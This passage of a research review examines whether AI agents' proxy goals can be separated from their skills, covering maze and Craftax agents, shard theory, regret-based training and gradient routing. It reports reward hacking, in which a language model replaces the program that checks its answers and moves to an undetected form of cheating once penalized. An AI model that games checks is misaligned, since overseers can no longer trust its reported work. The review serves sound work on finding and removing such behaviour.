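Bush considers two readings of the result. The grafted weights may belong to a mechanism that evaluates how well each action serves each goal, with the graft giving one goal more influence. Or the graft may simply strengthen reflexes the agent already had, such as mining coal when it sees some. Bush thinks long-term planning is unlikely to be involved and describes the agent as having "goal-conditioned reflexes" that one can partly retarget. Putting all the coal on the far side of a lake could distinguish the two readings. An agent that evaluates actions by whether they lead to coal should collect stone and build a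 bridge, whereas an agent with a stronger coal reflex should mine whatever coal it comes across but build no more bridges than before.

Under either reading, grafting could not give the agent an arbitrary goal. When Bush compared the weights that changed most for different rewards, the agent seemed to have separate sets of weights for particular goals, and no common set that could be adjusted to specify any goal. The tasks that Bush rewarded were all useful in the ordinary game, so the agent probably had some tendency to do them already. It would have had no such tendency to arrange stones in a circle, so a graft would have nothing to strengthen. The method also requires training a copy of the agent on the new goal to identify which weights to graft.

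This fits Pope's suspicion, in the same AXRP interview, that no process can align a system to an arbitrary goal, because goals are products of training. Bush suggests this limit may matter less for agents built on language models, since their training text covers almost anything one might want them to pursue.

In the Craftax study, Bush added or strengthened goals but never removed one, so the study does not test entanglement. Bush also measured only the new reward, not how well the grafted agents still played ordinary Craftax. A natural next experiment would be to reverse the changes for one goal, for example by subtracting from the original weights what fine-tuning on cows had added, and then count the agent's other achievements. Cows are food, however, so an agent that stopped hunting them might starve even if its other skills were intact. The experimenter would therefore have to feed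 it, just as one would have to supply keys in Keys and Chests.

### How far does the cheese's influence reach?

In 2024, a researcher used the mouse to examine what it means for context to activate a shard. The experiment used the network that Mini and colleagues had studied, but the mazes were 15 by 15 squares with no inner walls. The researcher expected the mouse to generally head for the top right and to respond to cheese only when close to it.

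The mouse's preferred moves did change mainly near the cheese, wherever the cheese was. To look for the same pattern inside the network, the researcher put the cheese in the bottom-left corner, moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal, and compared the activations with and without the cheese. The difference was about the same at every distance in early layers, but in later layers it was large when the mouse was next to the cheese and mostly gone about four squares away. The difference was largest in the fully connected layer that feeds both the actor and the critic.

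However, the network still encoded the presence of distant cheese. The researcher trained classifiers to detect whether the maze contained cheese, expecting them to fail in late layers when the mouse was far away. They were perfect in most layers and still 90% accurate at the policy output. A classifier needed more than 100 activations to detect the cheese reliably in the earliest layer tested after the image, but only one in the layer where Mini and colleagues had found their cheese-tracking channels. A probe with access to 10,000 activations in that layer also explained 98% of the variance in the distance between mouse and cheese.

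Information about distant cheese thus gets almost to the end of the network but hardly affects the next move, as one would expect of an inactive shard. But the researcher didn't change any activations, so these results show that the information can be read from the network but not whether the network uses it. The pattern in the late layers may also add little to the behavioral result, because those layers determine the next move and so should differ most wherever the cheese changes that move. And the mouse had never trained in mazes without walls, so the distance of four squares, measured along a single diagonal, may not apply to ordinary mazes.

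One of the study's side results bears more directly on entanglement. In a maze with no cheese or inner walls, the mouse clearly preferred the top right only when it was near an edge or another corner. In the middle, its preferred moves had no consistent direction. The pull toward the corner may therefore depend on nearby walls, as it would if the network computed the corner goal and the route together. But the network may just respond erratically to an empty maze because the image is unfamiliar. Restoring the walls a few at a time would show whether the pull returns only where there are passages to follow.

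Statistics from ordinary mazes also suggest that the mouse's goals depend on context. Peli Grietzer compared the mouse with a simple agent that has two fixed goals and values each one less the longer it takes to reach. If the cheese is worth C and is c steps away, and the corner is worth K and is k steps away, this agent goes for the cheese when

Cγᶜ > Kγᵏ,

where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9 and both goals worth 10, cheese 5 steps away has a value of 5.9 and a corner 8 steps away has a value of 4.3, so the agent goes for the cheese. Only the numbers of steps matter to this agent, so Grietzer considers the mouse's sensitivity to straight-line distances more "shard-like".

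Grietzer qualified this conclusion. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese no longer improved the predictions, though the distance from the cheese to the corner still had a strong influence. A more elaborate single objective might also explain the choices. For example, the mouse could behave as if it received a reward on every step for being close to the top right, plus a fixed reward for the cheese, without taking into account that reaching the cheese ends the game. Even if the mouse has several context-dependent goals, they could all share one route-finder.

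### Is shard theory precise enough to test?

Critics object that shard theory has no exact definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network, so almost any behavior of a trained agent can look like the work of shards after the fact. Turner has conceded that calling it a theory may have been a mistake, because it doesn't yet make precise predictions, but also argued that people can check informal ones. Before the maze experiments, Turner predicted that the mouse would sometimes go to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right region, and that once in that region it would search for cheese. Mini and colleagues confirmed the first part.

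Those predictions are about which goals an agent will have, and shard theory makes no comparably definite prediction about entanglement. If someone removed the mouse's corner goal and it still navigated well, that would fit shards that share a planner, while getting lost would fit a bundle of reflexes. The outcome would test the theory only if its supporters specified in advance when training turns reflexes into shards that share a planner, and whether the mouse's training had got that far.

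The theory may also exaggerate how local learned values are. *shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning, in which an animal or person learns to associate a response with a situation, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local.

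Another objection is that shards may form around the wrong things. Turner sketched a way to train an AI to care about diamonds by rewarding it around diamonds and relying on a diamond shard to form. Nate Soares, writing as So8res, doubted that one would. He thought training would more likely produce fragments that correlate with the objective, and that a powerful system pursuing those fragments would probably fill the universe with something other than diamond. If so, an agent made of shards could have many proxy goals, and an experimenter might have to remove all of them.

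### Would a stronger agent have a single goal?

A commenter on Grietzer's analysis argued that the maze network is too weak to reveal much about more capable agents. The commenter expected that as agents improve, perhaps even before they reach human level, describing them as pursuing one goal would become simpler and more accurate than describing them as collections of shards. Another argument for this view is that training on more varied tasks should weed out more proxies, because fewer of them coincide with reward in every task.

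Turner replied that the network was strong enough for its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, as did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Turner thought explicit search would be very awkward for a deep convolutional network to represent, so a bigger version wouldn't necessarily search. Turner also rejected the contrast between shards and consequences, arguing that an agent can choose actions for their predicted results without running a search that maximizes the same objective in every situation. Another commenter thought the simplicity of the task was a bigger limitation than the size of the network.

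They also disagreed about how easily the corner goal would disappear. The first commenter predicted that a slight change in training might produce a mouse that always goes for the cheese. Turner doubted this for many slight changes. Langosco and colleagues had found that their agents kept using position as a proxy until the region where cheese could appear was quite large. Even with a 15-by-15 region, which covers many mazes completely, Turner found a few runs in which the mouse ignored the cheese.

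The commenter proposed repeating the experiment with DreamerV3, a more powerful algorithm that learns a model of its environment. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 masters more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. The commenter offered even odds that a medium-sized or larger Dreamer agent would reach the cheese in more than 90% of the test mazes, compared with about 70% for the mouse, and gave it about a 20% chance of exceeding 99%. Turner expected the agent to learn faster but still miss the cheese in some test mazes, and would have been "somewhat surprised" by more than 90% and "very surprised" by more than 99%. Turner had not studied the algorithm closely and offered to do so before settling on odds. No published run of DreamerV3 on the cheese mazes seems to exist.

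The Craftax agent comes closest to a later test, because Craftax is much richer than a maze and the agent's designer hoped to find planning in it. In Bush's results, the agent's behavior looks more like a set of reflexes than the pursuit of a single goal. But the agent was model-free, so these results don't show what an agent with a learned model of its world would do.

Counting how often a Dreamer agent reaches the cheese wouldn't show whether its goals are entangled with its skill either. If it almost always reached the cheese, it would have no visible corner goal to remove. If it sometimes went to the corner, it would be a good subject for an ablation, because one network models the maze and another, the actor, chooses the moves. But according to the commenter, Dreamer doesn't search through possible plans while it plays. The actor responds to the world model's summary of the situation.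 If the actor had learned to find routes only as part of learning to reach the corner, removing its corner signal could leave the mouse unable to navigate, even with the world model intact.

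## Can training separate the goal from the skill?

Researchers who edit a finished agent must work with whatever arrangement of goal and skill its training produced. Designers can also change the training to try to stop the agent from learning the proxy goal, or to confine that goal to a part of the network they can remove later.

### A few misplaced coins

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents and varied how often the coin was placed somewhere other than the end of the level. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels, agents ran past a misplaced coin about a third as often as when it was never moved in training, and larger shares reduced this further. But the agents also died or got stuck more often. The researchers counted these capability failures on test levels where the coin was mostly in its usual place, so the test levels had not become much harder.

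They don't discuss why capability failures rose. One explanation is that the proxy goal and the skill rely on some of the same parts of the network. Randomly placed coins give the agent a reason to slow down or turn back, which could weaken the tendency to move right that it needs to clear wide pits.

The task is also harder because the agent has to spot coins anywhere on the screen and climb to them, using a network of the same size. Habits that help with this, such as jumping onto ledges to look for coins, could expose the agent to more hazards even when the coin is at the end.

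Alternatively, the agents may have had too little training. Each trained for a tenth as many steps as Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agent, which rarely failed a level. An agent with more to learn will have mastered less of it after the same number of steps. Randomly placed coins also give the agent less practice with later obstacles, because a level ends when the agent touches the coin, but this can't matter much when only 2% of levels have them.

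If the last explanation is right, the extra failures should disappear with longer training. To test the second, an experimenter could scatter extra rewarded coins along the way but always keep one at the end. The agent would have to make the same detours, but running right would never be a mistake. If capability failures rose just as much, the harder task would explain the increase. If shared machinery is the cause, the agent should fall into wide pits more often but not necessarily collide with more enemies. The constant bonus for moving right suggested earlier should also restore much of the lost skill in ordinary levels.

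Even a clear result would be indirect evidence about entanglement. Each agent in the series learned from scratch, so the experiment compares agents that were trained differently rather than removing a proxy goal from an agent that already has one.

### Choosing levels by regret

Designers may not know which levels would expose a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way of training that looks for such levels automatically. It uses regret, which is the difference between the best return any policy could achieve in a level and the return the agent achieves there:

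regret = best possible return − agent's return.

Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner, and 1% of its training mazes have the cheese somewhere else. If reaching the cheese is worth 1, the mouse's average regret is about 0.01, so ordinary training has little to correct. But its regret in each of the unusual mazes is close to 1, so a program that picks the levels with the highest regret will keep giving the mouse those mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. The ideal result is a minimax-regret policy, which has the lowest possible regret on its worst mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within a small margin of this ideal comes within the same margin of the best possible return on the intended goal, for any mix of levels from the same space.

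Selecting levels by regret matters because an impossible maze has a low return but no regret, since no agent could do better. When the levels with the lowest return were selected instead, about 80% of the stored mazes had cheese that the mouse could not reach, and the agents failed even at ordinary levels.

In practice, the program keeps a store of 4,096 levels. The simpler method, prioritized level replay, alternates between sampling new levels to find ones with high regret and training the agent on levels from the store. A second method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the variants with high regret. Both methods require the best possible return for a level, which the researchers either calculated exactly or estimated from the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

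They compared these methods with ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels in three grid games, with the share of distinguishing levels ranging from 0.001% to 10%:

- In a maze with cheese usually in the top-left corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of distinguishing levels to produce agents that went for the cheese. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less.
- In a maze with cheese usually on a dish, ordinary training needed about 1%, and regret-based training needed less.
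- In a version of Keys and Chests, ordinary training again needed about 10%. ACCEL did better with exact regret but worse with estimated regret. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels of this game, so the agent seldom achieves a high return there by chance, and the program underestimates what is possible.

ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games with as few as one distinguishing level in 100,000. When there were no distinguishing levels, the methods failed unless the changes to stored levels could create some, for example by moving the cheese.

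The share of distinguishing levels needed to overcome the proxy also depends on how the agent's input represents the game and how long training lasts. In the dish game, the input marked the dish in six grids and the cheese in only one, which made the dish the more prominent target. When the researchers marked the dish only once, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to the proxy at low shares. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, ordinary training gradually overcame the proxy after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved within 200 million.

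Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked that agents with a low intended return had kept their skill. In the two cheese games, every agent did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels, the agents that missed the cheese scored well on reaching the corner or the dish, so they were competently pursuing the proxy. In Keys and Chests, the low-return agents carried more keys than they could use. Only agents trained exclusively on distinguishing levels did badly in ordinary levels of this game.

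Agents that had learned to go for the cheese also reached it when it was in the corner, so they could still get there after losing the corner goal. This contrasts with the extra deaths in CoinRun. But these grids contain only scattered walls, with no enemies and no pits that require a run-up, so one would expect moving in a particular direction to share little with the skill of staying alive.

### Giving the goal its own input

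Another way to encourage separation is to tell the agent its goal. A goal-conditioned agent receives a description of the goal along with its current situation, and it is trained on many goals. A common technique is to take a recording of past behavior and treat a place the agent reached later in the recording as if it had been the goal. One recording can therefore teach the agent about many destinations.

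In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested how much the description of the goal matters. Their agents learned from fixed sets of recordings to move simulated bodies through mazes. In the main test, a four-legged robot called the ant had to cross a large maze. A learning method called GCIVL described each goal by its estimated distances from 256 landmarks.

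The ant reached its goal in 32.2% of attempts with these learned estimates, 30.0% with exact distances calculated from the map, and 31.9% with a fixed list of random numbers for each square of the maze. Each list identified its square but contained no information about distance.

Attaching the same kind of random code to the ant's own position instead of its goal raised success to about 71%. A version that needed no map added 256 numbers to the ant's input, the sines and cosines of random combinations of its coordinates, and raised success from 32.2% to 83.9%. Enlarging the part of the network that chooses actions had no such effect. The reason for the improvement is unclear, but the ant evidently benefits from a description of its position that makes different places easier to tell apart.

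These results suggest that the goal input does little more than specify the destination, and that the rest of the network holds the skill of getting there. If so, developers could replace an agent's goal by changing that input, without losing the skill.

However, the network might have learned this skill as either one general route-finder that works for any named square or a separate set of routes for each name. The random codes are compatible with both. A square's random code doesn't indicate where the square is, so the ant must have learned what each code means from the recordings. Leaving some squares out of the training goals and then asking for them would help distinguish the two possibilities. An ant with exact distances and a general route-finder might find an omitted square, but an ant with random codes could only guess.

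The study is also narrow. The agents received coordinates rather than images, and the position features did not help with manipulating objects or with the simplest bodies. The goal description mattered in some cases. For example, with the other learning method, exact distances raised success by 19.5 points in a medium-sized maze with a simple point-like body. The study also involved no proxy goal. If every training goal lay in the top-right corner, an agent could ignore its goal input and always go there, so a separate input helps only if training makes the agent use it.

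### Confining a goal to a removable part

Designers can also decide where in the network each goal develops. In ordinary training, every experience can change every parameter. The gradient, calculated backward through the network, gives the direction in which to adjust each one. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks parts of this calculation so that chosen experiences change only chosen parts of the network. All the parts still work together when the network produces an action.

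Researchers tried to separate the goal from the skill in an agent on a five-by-five grid with two special squares, a diamond and a ghost. The agent learned to reach both, but the researchers wanted it to go only to the diamond. In most episodes, the training program had no data on which of the two the agent had reached. But the agent could see which squares were under observation, so it could learn to avoid the ghost only when observed.

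The network had two modules, called experts, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the agent reached an observed diamond, the update changed only the diamond expert and trained the gate to select it. When the agent reached an observed ghost, the update did the same with the ghost expert. Unobserved episodes updated the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers switched off the ghost expert and tested the agent in 512 random grids. The agent scored 1 for reaching a diamond and −1 for reaching a ghost, with a discount for slow routes.

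The diamond expert did reasonably well with only 1% of squares observed. With 5% observed, it did as well as the alternatives did with about 30%. One alternative penalized the agent for reaching observed ghosts, and the agent learned to avoid those but still went to nearby unobserved ones. Another discarded all unobserved episodes, and the agent failed to learn the task.

This is one of the few experiments in which researchers removed an unwanted goal from an agent and then measured how well it reached another. The agent could still navigate, but its score depends on both choosing the right square and reaching it quickly, so we can't tell from the score alone how much skill it lost. The two experts may also have avoided entanglement because each learned its own way of crossing the five-by-five grid, which is easy enough to learn twice. In a game like CoinRun, each expert would need to learn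 about pits, enemies and jumping, and would have fewer experiences to learn from.

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing a capability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it, and claim only that their method could make the trade-off more favorable. In one of their language-model experiments, they confined what the model learned about 20 virology-related words to certain units, then deleted those units. The model's prediction error rose by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on general texts, so the deletion harmed general ability at least as much as its target. After 32 steps of further training on general text, the general error was only 0.03 above its original level. The biology error was still 0.18 above, even though the researchers had also retrained the model on two biology examples. Testing the model only immediately after the deletion would not have shown that most of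 its general ability could be recovered quickly.

### Removing reward hacks from language models

In a follow-up, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to larger models. They aimed to remove reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. Reward hacking differs from goal misgeneralization because the reward itself is faulty and reinforces the unwanted behavior. In both cases, though, the practical question is whether one can remove that behavior and keep the skill acquired alongside it.

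Their method, GRAFT, adds two small sets of neurons to a finished language model, one to keep and one to discard. During training, a monitor checks each of the model's attempts for hacks. If it detects one, the update changes only the neurons to be discarded. Otherwise, the update changes both sets. The researchers also train the model with only the kept neurons active, usually on separate tasks that don't allow hacking, so that it is trained in the form people will use.

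In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a target number. It returned both its solution and the program that checked it, so it could cheat by replacing the check. The monitor detected only the crudest form of cheating. When the researchers penalized the cheating that the monitor detected, the model switched to another form and cheated in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the complete model cheated in up to 38% of attempts, but in 1.6% after the researchers removed the discardable neurons. Before any of this training, it cheated in 4.7%. When cheating was impossible, the model without those neurons solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before training. Without routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the researchers removed one of the two sets of neurons.

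Forms of cheating that the monitor could not detect never became common. Ward and colleagues think the model had little to gain from them once it was earning reward by the crude method. The discarded neurons may also have absorbed related behavior that the monitor missed, but the evidence for this is weak.

Removing the neurons reduced skill in some tests but not others. On two sets of programming problems with a similar format, performance stayed the same or improved slightly. When the researchers changed the format more, removal lowered performance by 3 to 7 points in four of five versions, although the complete model hardly cheated more there than the original model did. The discarded neurons evidently contributed to useful skills as well as to cheating. This can happen because honest attempts update both the discarded neurons and the ones that are kept.

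Practice without the discarded neurons can also be essential. On six simpler tasks with a much smaller model, skipping this practice reduced performance almost to zero on two and below the untrained level on a third. With the larger model, skipping it made no significant difference.

Applying GRAFT to a proxy goal like reaching the corner would be harder. The monitor can detect cheating while it happens, but a mouse heading for cheese in the corner looks the same whichever goal it is pursuing. The researchers would need some mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and in some of those they would have to reward the mouse for reaching the empty corner. Otherwise the removable part would have nothing to learn from those trips. The experiment would then directly test entanglement, as long as the researchers also measured how well the mouse reached other destinations before and after they removed that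 part.

### Retraining, built-in separation and editing

The table compares these approaches with editing an agent after training. The entries come from different games and models, so they don't show how the methods would rank on a single task.

| Method | What designers must know about the proxy | Cost in skill | How complete the removal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on distinguishing levels | Which levels expose it, or a source of levels that includes some | More deaths in CoinRun; no visible loss in grid mazes | Nearly complete in some games, but some agents still miss cheese in certain places |
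| Separate goal input | Nothing specific, but training must vary the goal | Not tested with a proxy | Not tested with a proxy |
| Removable part | How to recognize some instances of it during training | From none to almost all of the skill, depending on the task and on practice without the part | Cheating fell below its original level in the main GRAFT experiment |
| Editing after training | Which activations or weights carry it | Little for narrow edits, more for broad ones | Usually partial; subtracting the maze agent's corner signal had no effect |

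Regret-based training requires the least knowledge of the proxy, since it can find levels where the cheese is not in the corner without anyone first identifying the corner as the proxy. But it needs a reliable reward in those levels and a way to generate them. If the cheese is in the corner of every maze the designers can generate, neither regret nor reward can favor the cheese over the corner. For editing, the designers can build levels that distinguish the two goals just to study the finished agent, but they then have to find the goal inside its network.

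Designers can completely separate the goal from the skill by withholding unwanted information from the agent, if that information has its own input. For example, the concept-bottleneck agents that learned Pong without the opponent's position could not follow the opponent's paddle. Designers can't withhold the corner of a maze in the same way, because the agent needs to see the corridors there.

The losses of skill are also hard to compare because they arise at different times. An agent that trains on distinguishing levels can adapt its skill as its goal changes, and an agent with a removable part can practice without it. An agent edited after training has no further practice in which to adapt. An edit may therefore severely reduce a network's skill even when different training would have given it the same skill with a different goal.

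Success in training does not show that an existing agent's proxy goal was separable from its skill. If a new mouse learns to reach cheese anywhere, its designers have the navigator they wanted, but they still don't know whether the old mouse could have navigated without its corner goal. Briefly retraining the old mouse would tell them more if they tested its skill at every stage. If its skill dropped early and then recovered, that would suggest that the skill had depended on the old goal and that training had then rebuilt it. Skill that held steady while the goal changed would suggest that the two had been separate, though training could also have repaired the skill gradually through small changes in many parts of the network.
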